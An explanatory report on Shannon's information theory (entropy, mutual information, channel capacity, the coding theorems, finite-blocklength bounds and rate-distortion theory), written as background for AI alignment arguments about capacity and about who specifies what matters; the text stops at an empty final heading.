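# Shannon's communication theory and rate-distortion theory as background for alignment arguments

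## How did Shannon measure information?

Information theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how short a description of a message can be, and how fast messages can pass through a noisy medium and still arrive intact. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, founded it in 1948. Engineers use it to design modems and file compressors, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely use its quantities. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, use it mostly to reason about how a system could summarise the world and how much of their wishes people can convey to the system.

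Some alignment arguments use Shannon's quantities, such as entropy and mutual information, along with inequalities that hold for a single message. Others use his coding theorems, whose guarantees hold only in the limit of very long messages. The theorems are stated in terms of the quantities, so this report explains the quantities first.

### A message as a choice from a set

Engineers in the 1940s had several new ways of modulating a signal, which traded bandwidth against resistance to noise, and they wanted a general theory of what any such system could achieve. Shannon (1948) set out to supply one in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and named Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley as predecessors. Nyquist had found in 1924 that the speed of a telegraph line grows with the logarithm of the number of current levels it uses. Hartley proposed in 1928 to measure information by the logarithm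 of the number of messages the sender could have chosen, so that n symbols from an alphabet of S letters amount to n log S. With a logarithm, two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, even though the number of possible states is squared. Hartley's paper inspired Shannon, as he recalled in an interview (Shannon and Price, 1984), but it did not account for noise, the best encoding or probability.

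Shannon's model of communication has five parts. A *source* produces the message, for instance the text of a telegram. A *transmitter* turns the text into a signal, here dots, dashes and spaces. The *channel* is the medium that carries the signal, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, and noise may disturb the signal on the way. A *receiver* reconstructs the message from the signal that arrives, and the *destination* is the person or machine the message is meant for. Later writers usually call the transmitter an encoder and the receiver a decoder, and they call the agreed pair of encoding and decoding rules a code.

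Shannon made a theory possible by treating the message as one selected from a set of possible messages. The designer of a telegraph does not know which telegram the next customer will send, so the apparatus has to work for all possible telegrams. The design depends on what those telegrams are and how probable each one is. Shannon therefore modelled a source as a random process that picks symbols one after another, with probabilities that may depend on the earlier symbols. To show that this was not absurd for a human language, he generated imitation English by randomly picking letters, and then words, with the frequencies found in real English. The version that matched the frequencies of word pairs includes the phrase "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer".

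The amount of information in a text therefore depends on the probabilities assigned to it, not on the text alone. One of Shannon's examples is a machine that calculates the digits of pi. The digits look random but are fully determined, so a second machine at the receiving end could compute them without a channel, and the first machine produces zero bits of information. An engineer who finds a second machine impractical may choose to ignore this knowledge and treat the digits as random, in which case each digit counts for log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Everything below assumes the probabilities are known.

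### Entropy and what reduces it

For a random quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), Shannon defined the *entropy* as

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to the statistician John Tukey. Each outcome contributes log₂(1/p(x)) bits, which is large for rare outcomes, and entropy is the average of these values, weighted by probability. With a fair coin, either result contributes 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. With a coin that lands heads 11% of the time, heads contributes about 3.18 bits and tails about 0.17, so the entropy is 0.11 × 3.18 + 0.89 × 0.17, or about 0.5 bit. A coin with two heads has zero entropy because its result is certain.

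Shannon listed three requirements for a measure of information. It should change continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely options, and splitting a choice into two successive choices should leave the total the same, with the second choice weighted by how often it arises. He proved that only −Σ p log p, up to the choice of unit, meets all three. But he called the proof unnecessary for the theory and said the definitions would be justified by their consequences, chiefly the coding theorems.

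*Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(x|y).

An observation can leave an observer less sure than before, but observing never increases uncertainty on average. In an example adapted from Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023), someone tosses two fair coins, and a lamp lights if at least one shows heads. The lamp is on three times in four, so its entropy is about 0.81 bit. If the second coin shows heads, the lamp is certainly on and no uncertainty remains. If it shows tails, the lamp depends only on the first coin, and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit. These two outcomes are equally likely, so the average uncertainty after seeing the second coin is 0.5 bit, less than the original 0.81.

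The difference between the two entropies is the *mutual information*:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

In the lamp example, the mutual information is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bit. It is symmetric, so the lamp reveals exactly as much about the second coin as the coin does about the lamp, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. Shannon called it the rate of transmission. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, Robert Fano, an electrical engineer at MIT, gave it its modern name. They regard the quantity as the real novelty of Shannon's 1948 paper, since physicists already knew entropy from statistical mechanics.

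One further quantity compares two sets of probabilities for the same thing. The *KL divergence*, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it in 1951, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)],

where P holds the true probabilities and Q the assumed ones. It measures the extra bits per symbol that a designer pays for building a code around the wrong distribution. Shannon's paper contains a convenient case: four letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111. This code uses 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, exactly the entropy. Suppose that the letters are in fact equally frequent. The same code now averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 digits, where a plain two-digit code would do, and the divergence is the missing 0.25 bit.

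KL divergence can change when the two distributions are swapped, so it is not a distance. Encoding tosses of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time as if it were fair takes an extra 0.50 bit per toss on average, while encoding a fair coin as if it landed heads 11% of the time takes an extra 0.68. If the assumed distribution Q gives probability zero to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

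Mutual information is also a KL divergence, between the true joint probabilities of X and Y and the probabilities they would have if they were independent. It is the average extra code length needed to encode X and Y together as if they were unrelated. Polyanskiy and Wu define mutual information this way and trace this form to the last appendix of Shannon's paper.

### One channel worked through

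A channel, mathematically, is just a rule p(y|x) that gives the probability of each received symbol for each symbol sent. How much information gets through depends also on how often the sender uses each symbol, and that is for the sender to choose. Shannon therefore defined the *channel capacity* as the mutual information under the best choice:

C = max I(X;Y), over all input distributions p(x).

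The simplest noisy example is the *binary symmetric channel*. The sender transmits a 0 or a 1, and with probability p the channel flips it, independently each time. Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Since mutual information is symmetric, one can compute it from the receiving end, as H(Y) − H(Y|X). Once the input is known, the only thing left uncertain about the output is whether a flip occurred, so H(Y|X) = h(p) whatever the sender does. The output is a binary symbol, so H(Y) is at most 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit when the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often. Hence

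C = 1 − h(p).

At p = 0.11 the capacity is 1 − 0.5, or about 0.5 bit per use. A sender who transmitted a 1 only 11% of the time would get 0.21 bit per use through the same channel, which is why capacity is defined as the maximum over all input distributions.

| Flip probability p | h(p) | Capacity, bits per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
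| 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Flipping 11% of the digits destroys half of the information because the recipient doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon illustrated this with a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The uncertainty about which ten digits are wrong amounts to 81 bits a second, so the channel transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than the 990 found by subtracting only the number of errors. This figure comes from a formula, and the coding theorem for noisy channels shows that messages can actually arrive at that rate with few errors.

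In the row for p = 0.5, the output is a fair coin toss whatever the sender transmits. Its entropy is 1 bit per symbol, the highest a binary signal can have, but its mutual information with the input is zero. Half of the digits still come out right by chance, so counting correct digits would wrongly give a rate of 500 bits a second. Shannon pointed out that the recipient could do equally well by ignoring the channel and flipping a coin. High entropy in a signal is therefore no evidence that the signal carries information about anything in particular.

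### Processing adds nothing

Suppose that a receiver takes the noisy signal Y and computes something from it, Z, by any method, including a randomised one. If Z depends on the original X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

This is the *data-processing inequality*. The proof takes two lines. The information that Y and Z together carry about X can be split up in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

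The term I(X;Z|Y) is zero, because once Y is known, Z gives no further information about X. So I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z), which cannot be negative. I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) are equal exactly when Z keeps all the information in Y about X, in which case statisticians call Z a sufficient statistic. Information is lost, for example, when fair bits pass through two binary symmetric channels in a row, each with p = 0.11. Together the channels flip a bit about 19.6% of the time, and the information falls from 0.5 bit after the first channel to 0.29 bit after the second.

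Later writers often correctly credit the data processing inequality to Shannon's 1948 paper, although the paper doesn't use that name. In Appendix 7, Shannon argued that no operation on the received signal, "even though it involves statistical elements", can increase the rate of transmission.

Processing can still be useful under the inequality, because mutual information does not account for how hard information is to extract. Decoding a compressed photograph adds no information, but nobody can recognise the face until a program has done it. The inequality applies only when everything the receiver learns about the source comes through Y. Someone who checks a garbled telegram, Y, against the sender's carbon copy can learn more than Y contains.

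### What a bit leaves out

Shannon granted that messages usually have meaning, but wrote that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." That is sensible when designing a telephone network, but it matters when people use his measure to talk about knowledge or values, because the measure ignores what messages mean.

Suppose a message consists of two independent bits, one recording whether a patient has a disease, with even odds, and the other recording a fair coin toss. If one channel delivers only the diagnosis and another only the toss, each has exactly 1 bit of mutual information with the message, so this measure does not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires somebody to name the variable of interest, V. If V is the diagnosis, its mutual information with the channel's output, I(V;Y), is 1 bit for the first channel and 0 for the second.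 Shannon's quantities can therefore account for relevance, but the user has to supply V and its statistical relation to the signal, which is the hard part in many of the problems where people would like to apply the theory.

The last row of the table shows that mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the actual receiver interprets the signal correctly. A channel that flips every bit has the same capacity as a perfect one, because a receiver who knows about the inversion can undo it. A receiver who doesn't know will read every bit as its opposite, but the mutual information is still 1 bit per use. Mutual information measures what an ideal recipient who knows all the probabilities could extract. Shannon did account for the destination's needs at one point, through a numerical measure of how bad each error is, which led to his later work on approximate reproduction.

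Fano thought that the field's name had done some of the damage, because "information theory" suggests a theory about information, when its subject is the transmission of information. *TMI*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, quotes the remark and describes the craze behind it. *Fortune* magazine introduced the theory to the public in December 1953 and compared it to relativity and quantum mechanics. Shannon had seen a draft and asked the writer to tone down the comparison. Researchers were soon applying the theory to birdsong. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, John Pierce (1973), a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, judged that even the early papers on the subject, those published through 1950, were mostly irrelevant to Shannon's work.

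In 1955 Louis de Rosa, chairman of the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in 1956 with a short editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments", and that its inflated popularity could collapse overnight once people noticed that a few exciting words like *information* and *entropy* do not solve all problems. He described its core as a strictly deductive branch of mathematics, with results aimed in a very specific direction that might not be relevant to psychology or economics. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields and thought some results were already promising, but said that establishing an application required a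 "slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just translating the words into a new domain.

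## What do the 1948 coding theorems promise, and under what assumptions?

The deductive core that Shannon wanted to protect consists chiefly of two theorems. The *source coding theorem* sets a limit on how far a designer can compress the messages of a given source. The *noisy-channel coding theorem* sets a limit on how fast a sender can transmit messages through a noisy channel and still have them arrive intact. One half of each theorem shows that some code comes as close to the limit as one likes, and the other half shows that no code beats it. The two halves need different assumptions, so a writer who uses either theorem should know which half the argument relies on.

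### Compression by counting likely strings

Suppose someone tosses the 11% coin 1,000 times and records the result. There are 2^1000 possible strings of heads and tails, so a plain record takes 1,000 bits. But the number of heads is nearly always close to 110. Any particular string with 110 heads has probability 0.11^110 × 0.89^890, or about 2^−500, and since probabilities add up to 1, there can be at most about 2^500 strings like it. Numbering those strings and recording only the number takes about 500 bits.

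The exponent is 1,000 times the entropy because the logarithm of a string's probability is a sum with one term per toss. Over many independent tosses, the average term settles near its expected value, which is minus the entropy. Shannon proved that the long strings from a source with entropy H divide into a group of negligible total probability and a *typical* group, in which every string of length N has probability close to 2^(−HN). The likeliest string here, 1,000 tails, is not typical. Its probability of 2^−168 is higher than any typical string's, but a single string adds almost nothing to the total probability.

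The source coding theorem shows that codes can bring the average rate as close to H bits per symbol as one likes, but that no code can average less than H if the decoder must be able to recover every message.

The figure of about 500 bits comes from a limit as the number of tosses grows, though, and 1,000 tosses are still some way from it. The number of heads has a standard deviation of about 10, and each extra head makes a string eight times less likely. A list that covers 99.9% of the probability has to include strings with up to about 142 heads, and numbering them takes about 585 bits, or 0.585 bit per toss. With a million tosses, the same coverage takes 0.503 bit per toss. With only 400 bits for the 1,000 tosses, a designer can cover about 0.1% of the probability, even by choosing the likeliest strings.

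Codes use fewer digits on average when they give likelier strings shorter codewords. In Shannon's construction, a string of probability p gets log₂(1/p) binary digits, rounded up, so the average length exceeds the entropy by less than one digit per message, however short the message is. That excess can still be a large share of a short message. For example, suppose a coin is biased toward tails and has an entropy of about half a bit per toss. Coding each toss separately takes one digit, twice the entropy. Coding tosses in pairs, with 0 for two tails, 10 and 110 for the mixed pairs and 111 for two heads, lowers the average to 0.66 digits per toss. Coding them in blocks of 1,000 lowers it to less than 0.501.

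### Sending through noise

Shannon showed that at any transmission rate below a channel's capacity C, there are codes that make the probability of error as small as one likes. No code can do this at a rate above C. Simple repetition also reduces errors, but it lowers the rate. On the binary symmetric channel that flips 11% of digits, sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to 3.4% and the transmission rate to a third of a bit per use. Sending each bit five times cuts them to 1.1% and a fifth of a bit. Repetition can make the probability of error arbitrarily small only if the transmission rate falls toward zero.

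Shannon's proof shows that a code chosen at random is probably good, but it doesn't identify a particular good code. To see why, suppose a sender uses a channel 1,000 times to convey one of 2^400 messages. The rate is 0.4 bit per use, below the channel's capacity of 0.5.

1. Assign each message a codeword of 1,000 binary digits by tossing a fair coin for every digit, and give the complete list to both sender and receiver.
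2. The channel flips about 110 digits of whichever codeword the sender transmits. The receiver looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 142 places. The true codeword passes this test 99.9% of the time.
3. About 2^585 strings lie within 142 flips of the received string, out of 2^1000. A wrong codeword, being random, is among them with probability 2^−415.
4. There are 2^400 wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 2^−15, or about 1 in 33,000.

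The total probability of error is therefore about 0.1%, averaged over all the codebooks that the coin could have produced. At least one codebook must do as well as the average. As the blocks grow, the number of strings that could plausibly have caused the received one approaches 2^(nh(p)) for n uses, and the expected number of wrong candidates approaches 2^(−n(C−R)) at rate R, which goes to zero exactly when R is below C. Shannon added that almost all the codes in his random collection come close to the ideal.

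### Why no code goes faster

The other half of the theorem rests on an inequality due to Fano. Let W be one of M equally likely messages, let Ŵ be the receiver's guess, and let Pₑ be the probability that the guess is wrong. Then

H(W|Ŵ) ≤ h(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1).

To remove all remaining doubt about W, a helper could first tell the receiver whether the guess was right, which is worth at most h(Pₑ) bits. If it was wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, the helper must also pick out the right message from the other M − 1. Since H(W|Ŵ) is log₂ M minus the mutual information, and h(Pₑ) is at most 1, a little rearranging gives

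Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M,

where I is the mutual information between the message and whatever the receiver has observed. By the data-processing inequality, clever decoding cannot raise I.

Over n uses of a memoryless channel, I is at most nC. A sender who tries to send 600 bits over 1,000 uses of the channel above therefore faces an error probability of at least 1 − 501/600, or about 16%. Jacob Wolfowitz later proved a stronger result, that above capacity the error probability approaches 1 as the blocks get longer.

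Fano's inequality applies even to a single message, with no code and no limit as block length grows. If a receiver has to identify one of 1,024 equally likely messages, which takes 10 bits, and has only 4 bits of information about it, the receiver has at least a 50% chance of being wrong. The impossibility half of the theorem therefore has a version for single messages, but the half that promises reliable communication does not. Having 10 bits of mutual information on average, or 10 bits of nominal capacity, guarantees nothing about one message.

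### Joining the two theorems

A designer can compress a source to nearly H bits per symbol and then protect those bits with a channel code. If the source produces one symbol per channel use and H is below C, the designer can make the probability of error as small as they like. For example, a channel that flips 1% of digits can carry up to 1.84 tosses of the 11% coin per use, which is the channel's capacity of 0.92 bits divided by the coin's entropy of 0.5 bits. If H exceeds C, the receiver is left with at least H − C bits of uncertainty per symbol.

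An engineer can design the compressor without knowing the channel, and the channel code without knowing the source, because only a stream of bits passes between them. Shannon noticed that redundancy left in the source can also be used to correct errors. Telegraph companies could have halved their transmission times by compressing English properly, but they left most of its redundancy in, and the receiving clerk could reconstruct garbled letters from context.

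### When the probabilities are wrong or unknown

So far we have assumed that the designer knows every probability exactly. If the designer's guess is wrong, the code uses extra bits, on average equal to the KL divergence between the true and guessed distributions. An overconfident guess can add more bits than treating all outcomes as equally likely. For example, a coin that lands heads 10% of the time needs about 0.47 bits per toss, but a code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit, the same as no compression. A code designed for a coin that lands heads once in 10,000 tosses uses 1.33 bits on average.

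A *universal code* avoids the need for a good guess by estimating the statistics from the message itself. For 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the encoder can first send the number of heads, which takes 10 bits, and then identify which of the strings with that many heads occurred. With 110 heads there are about 2^495 such strings, so the total is about 506 bits, roughly 1% more than with a known bias.

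The Lempel-Ziv codes, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1977 and 1978, do this for much richer sources by replacing each repeated phrase with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. Their rate approaches the source's entropy per symbol for any source that is *stationary*, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and *ergodic*, meaning that a single long enough sample shows all of those statistics. Shannon generally assumed ergodic sources too. His example of a non-ergodic source picks one of two random processes at the start and keeps using it, so no sample, however long, shows what the other would have produced. Even for stationary ergodic sources, the guarantee holds only in the limit of long messages. No single speed of convergence applies to all of them, because a source with a long memory may have an enormous number of unknown probabilities to estimate, compared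 with one for a coin.

English is such a source. In 1948 Shannon estimated its redundancy at roughly 50%, counting patterns up to about eight letters long, which leaves about 2.4 bits per character for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. In 1951 he had people guess a text letter by letter. He calculated from the number of guesses they needed that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for someone who has seen the previous 100 letters, and he thought the figure levelled off at about that distance.

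Language models make it possible to run the experiment with longer contexts, since they give a probability for every possible continuation, not just a best guess. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four models to measure how many bits it takes to encode the next piece of real text, given what came before. On average, this code length is never below the true entropy, because it equals the entropy plus the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. But in web text the code length was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. Poetry took more bits and seemed to level off, though Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the texts or from the models' training data.

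After more than 75 years, the upper bound on the entropy of English is still falling, and it depends on which kind of English is measured. The result also affects what counts as a long message. If a character depends on others 10,000 places back, a block of text must be much longer than 10,000 characters for its averages to settle reliably.

### When messages are short

For decades engineers knew the capacity of a channel but had no good general estimate of how much of it a code of a given length could use. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, supplied one. For the binary symmetric channel, the best rate over n uses with error probability ε is approximately

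R ≈ C − √(V/n) Q⁻¹(ε) + (log₂ n)/(2n).

Here V, the *dispersion*, measures how much the channel's behaviour varies from use to use. For this channel it equals p(1 − p) [log₂((1 − p)/p)]². Q⁻¹(ε) is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability ε. With p = 0.11 and an error probability ε of 0.001, V is 0.89 and Q⁻¹(ε) is 3.09. At 500 uses the formula gives 0.500 − 0.130 + 0.009, or about 0.38 bit per use.

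| Channel uses | Best rate, bits per use | Share of capacity | Message length, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.31 | 63% | 63 |
| 500 | 0.38 | 76% | 189 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 83% | 413 |
| 3,000 | 0.45 | 90% | 1,346 |
| 10,000 | 0.47 | 94% | 4,716 |

The approximation is good here. Polyanskiy and colleagues also calculated strict upper and lower limits on the message length for this channel, and these differ by only three or four bits. The penalty shrinks with the square root of the block length, so halving it requires blocks four times as long. When a sender uses the channel only once to send one bit, no code can reduce the error rate below 11%.

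A code can reach capacity without long blocks if the noise is regular enough. Shannon described a channel that corrupts at most one digit in every block of seven, with the eight possibilities (no error, or an error in one of the seven positions) equally likely. Its capacity is 4/7 bits per digit, and a code by Richard Hamming, with four message digits and three check digits, reaches that rate without errors. Shannon called the example somewhat unrealistic.

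If feedback lets the sender see what arrived and stop once the receiver is sure, the channel with p = 0.11 reaches 90% of capacity in 200 uses on average, compared with 3,000 without feedback, according to Polyanskiy and Wu. Comparing capacities alone would miss this gain, because feedback does not raise the capacity of a memoryless channel.

### Two ends designed together, at no cost

Step 1 of the random-coding argument gave the sender and the receiver the same codebook, and the rate does not count the information needed to share it. To a receiver without the codebook, the transmission looks like coin tosses. The codebook in the example lists 2^400 strings, too many for anyone to write down. Polyanskiy and colleagues showed that *linear* codes can perform as well on this channel. In a linear code, a grid of binary digits, here 400 by 1,000, determines all the codewords. The sender and receiver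 must still agree on those 400,000 digits in advance. That is negligible for two modems that will exchange millions of messages, but for two parties who will exchange a single 400-bit message, it is 1,000 times the length of the message.

The theorems also place no limit on computation or delay. A decoder that followed the proof would compare the received string with 2^400 candidates. Shannon called this route to good codes "generally impractical". He also noted that nearly ideal coding requires a long delay at both ends, because the encoder has to wait for a whole block before it can start and the decoder has to wait before it can finish. Engineers spent the following decades finding codes that computers can decode quickly. By 2010, Polyanskiy and colleagues attributed about half of the remaining gap between the best practical codes and capacity to finite block length, and better code design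 cannot remove that half. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that some well-known short codes now come very close to the finite-length limit.

The impossibility half of the theorems still holds despite these complications. An encoder and decoder that have never agreed on a code, or have little time to compute, cannot do better than the ideal pair, so the upper limits still apply to them.

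### Is channel capacity a fungible resource?

Some writers on agency and AI alignment infer from the joined theorems that capacity is fungible, meaning that it is limited, like money or energy, but can be used for anything. Shannon showed that bits can represent any signal and that any channel can carry bits, whereas a telephone engineer in 1920 would have thought that speech and Morse code need different equipment. Where capacity is scarce, such as between the departments of a company or the cells of an organism, these writers therefore expect a well-optimised system to use it about as efficiently as it uses money or energy, because otherwise the system could free some capacity and do better.

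The careful version of the argument includes three qualifications: the efficiency is an average over long messages, someone must be able to build a suitable encoder and decoder, and a need for speed can still justify specialised hardware. With these qualifications, the claim about channels is correct, and it fairly describes the internet, which carries films and bank transfers over the same cables.

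The conditions matter a lot in the other cases. In one long block, 1,000 uses of the channel in the table carry about 413 bits. Split into five separate messages, each of which the receiver must act on before the next begins, they carry about 313 bits in total, and each message has its own chance of error. The capacity is the same in both cases, but the number of bits carried per use depends on how long the receiver can wait. A cell that must respond to a toxin within seconds, or a manager who reads one memo and decides, is much closer to the case of five short messages, and often closer to a single use of the channel.

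The prediction about optimised systems needs a further step, because the existence of an efficient code does not imply that evolution or a reorganisation will find it. A better encoder is useless, or harmful, until the decoder changes to match. Telegraph companies left about half of their capacity unused by the standard of ideal compression, and gained tolerance of errors in return. But commercial users adopted code books that replaced common phrases with groups of four or five letters, and telegraph offices reduced standard birthday greetings to short strings of numbers. In those cases the messages were predictable, and the sender and receiver had the same book.

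## How few bits suffice when some error is allowed?

The source coding theorem is about messages that the receiver must recover exactly. A sound wave or a temperature can't be sent exactly, since an exact record of a continuous quantity takes infinitely many bits and every real channel has a finite capacity. In the last part of his 1948 paper, Shannon wrote that this point "evades the real issue", because in practice people need a continuous signal only to within some tolerance. He then asked how many bits a given tolerance requires.

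Shannon needed a way to measure how bad an imperfect copy is. He argued that, for long messages from an ergodic source, any reasonable way of grading a communication system amounts to averaging a function ρ(x, y), which measures how undesirable it is to receive y when the sender sent x. His examples include the squared difference between two signals, the fraction of wrong symbols, and the fraction of spoken words that a listener misunderstands. He had no formula for the last, but thought enough experiments could in principle determine it.

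Eleven years later, Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, worked the idea out in detail for sources that emit discrete symbols. There the function becomes a table, the *distortion measure*, whose entry d(x, x̂) is the cost of reproducing the symbol x as x̂. The *rate-distortion function* is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all rules p(x̂|x) whose average distortion is at most D.

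The definition mirrors that of capacity, but the source is fixed, and we choose the rule that turns originals into copies so that the mutual information is as small as the tolerance allows.

The theorem applies to a memoryless source with known probabilities and a table of finite costs. Codes with a rate just above this minimum, R(D), can bring the average distortion as close to D as one likes, given long enough blocks. No code with a rate below R(D) can keep the average distortion at or below D.

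### Fair bits

Suppose that the source emits fair bits and every wrong bit costs 1, so that D is the fraction of errors. Once the receiver has the copy, the only remaining doubt about each original bit is whether the copy is wrong, which amounts to at most h(D). The copy must therefore carry at least 1 − h(D) bits about the original, and a rule that makes errors at random with probability D carries exactly that much. So

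R(D) = 1 − h(D), for D up to one half.

At half a bit per symbol, the best codes get 11% of the bits wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluating R(D). Lossy Source-Channel separation* points out that the obvious method, storing every second bit and guessing the rest, gets 25% wrong at the same rate. If 25% errors are acceptable, 0.19 bit per symbol is enough.

Even when bits are independent and none helps to predict another, a code can do better than storing every second bit and guessing the rest, because it can spread its errors over a block. For example, a code can store only the majority value of three fair bits and write it out three times. Two of the eight possible strings come back perfect and the other six come back with one error, so on average 25% of the bits are wrong. Storing every second bit gives the same error rate but uses half a bit per symbol instead of a third.

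Longer blocks do better, and a random codebook again shows how well. The encoder and decoder share a list of 2^508 random strings of 1,000 bits each. For each source string, the encoder finds a listed string that differs from it in at most 110 places and sends that string's number, which takes 508 bits. A random string is that close with probability about 2^−504.5, so on average about 11 strings on the list qualify, and the chance that none does is below 1 in 50,000. This code uses 0.508 bit per symbol, close to the limit of 0.5. The codewords must be close enough together that nearly every source string has one nearby, whereas in the channel-coding proof they had to be far enough apart that the receiver would not confuse them. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, describe channel coding as packing spheres into a space and rate distortion as covering a space with spheres.

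The impossibility half of the rate-distortion theorem, like those of the 1948 theorems, does not require long blocks. An encoder that sends k bits conveys at most k bits of mutual information, so it cannot reduce a single symbol's average distortion to D if R(D) is more than k.

### A continuous source

For a quantity with a normal (Gaussian) distribution of variance σ², and squared error as the distortion,

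R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² · 2^(−2R).

Each additional bit per sample therefore cuts the smallest possible average squared error to a quarter. With no bits, the receiver guesses the mean and the error is σ². With one bit per sample, the smallest possible error is 0.25σ².

A code that describes one sample at a time cannot reach that limit. With one bit per sample, the best method is to record whether the sample is above or below the mean, and the receiver then guesses a value 0.80σ from the mean on that side. Cover and Thomas calculate an average squared error of 0.363σ² for this method, about 45% above the limit of 0.25σ². Only codes that describe many samples together come close to the limit, even when the samples are independent.

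### Sending an approximate copy through noise

A designer can combine a lossy compressor with a channel code, just as with a lossless compressor. If the source produces one symbol per channel use, distortion D is attainable when R(D) is below C and unattainable when R(D) is above C. Shannon's 1959 paper gives the same result as a limit of C/R(D) source symbols per second when the channel's capacity is C bits per second. In the code he sketched in 1948, nearly all the errors in the final copy come from the encoder's deliberate rounding, because the channel code removes errors from noise.

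Sometimes a sender can reach the limit without any coding. The channel that flips 11% of digits has a capacity of half a bit, so no system that uses it once per fair bit can get fewer than 11% of the bits wrong, and sending the raw bits gets exactly 11% wrong. A separate compressor and channel code need long blocks to do as well. They are also more fragile, which MIT OpenCourseWare lists as a weakness of the classical theory. If the channel starts flipping 15% of digits, the raw bits arrive with 15% errors. The channel decoder, designed for less noise, will usually pick the wrong codeword, and the decompressor will then produce an unrelated string with about half the bits wrong.

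### Who supplies the distortion measure?

Everything so far takes the table of error penalties as given. Nothing in the mathematics ensures that the penalties reflect what anyone cares about, and the choice of penalties can completely change which code is best.

Suppose a source emits a 1, perhaps an alarm, with probability 0.01 and otherwise a 0. If all errors count equally and the designer tolerates a 1% error rate, R(D) is zero, because the encoder can send nothing while the receiver always writes 0. Now suppose missing a 1 has a distortion of 100, while a false alarm still has a distortion of 1. Always writing 0 then gives an average distortion of 0.01 × 100 = 1, slightly worse than the 0.99 from always writing 1.

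| Code | Bits per symbol | Average distortion if all errors cost 1 | Average distortion if a missed 1 costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Always write 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Report every 1, with as many false alarms as real ones | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An exact record of this source takes 0.08 bit per symbol, and the code in the last row uses three quarters of that. If a miss counts as a distortion of 100, the code uses essentially the fewest bits that can bring the average distortion down to 0.01. If all errors count equally, those bits are wasted, because always writing 0 gives the same distortion with no bits. An optimal compressor uses bits only to lower the measured distortion, so if the designer has chosen the wrong distortion table, a better compressor will discard the alarms more thoroughly.

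Even the choice of units can determine which quantities a code keeps information about. Suppose two independent Gaussian quantities have variances of 16 and 1, and the total error is the sum of their squared errors. Cover and Thomas show that the best code gives bits only to quantities whose variance exceeds a certain threshold, which falls as more bits become available. Here the first two bits go to the quantity with the higher variance, and the receiver guesses the mean of the other. Recording that other quantity in centimetres instead of metres raises its variance to 10,000, so it gets the first 4.6 bits instead.

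Squared error is popular because it is easy to calculate with, but it can be a poor guide to what people perceive. Shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, yet a listener hears almost no difference. The theory also concerns *average* distortion. Cover and Thomas note that it does not directly address the case where a designer cares about the worst error in a sequence.

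### Deriving the measure from a relevant variable

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed a way to avoid writing the table by hand. The user names a second variable Y that the compressed signal should be informative about. For a recording of speech, Y might be the words spoken. The method then looks for a compressed version Z of the signal X that makes

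I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

as small as possible, where β sets how many bits of description one bit about Y is worth. The information about Y that compression loses, I(X;Y) − I(Y;Z), equals the average KL divergence between the probabilities of Y given the original signal and those given the compressed one. That divergence takes the place of the distortion measure, and it follows from the joint statistics of X and Y.

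For the earlier message containing a diagnosis and a coin toss, the method keeps whichever of the two the user names as Y. The user still has to choose what matters, but can do so by naming a variable instead of assigning a penalty to every possible error. However, this leaves out some of the information in a table of penalties, such as how serious a miss is. The rare alarm above carries 0.08 bit per symbol whether the penalty for a miss is 1 or 100, so a bottleneck with the alarm as its relevant variable gives the same result in both cases.

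### Language-model training as lossy compression

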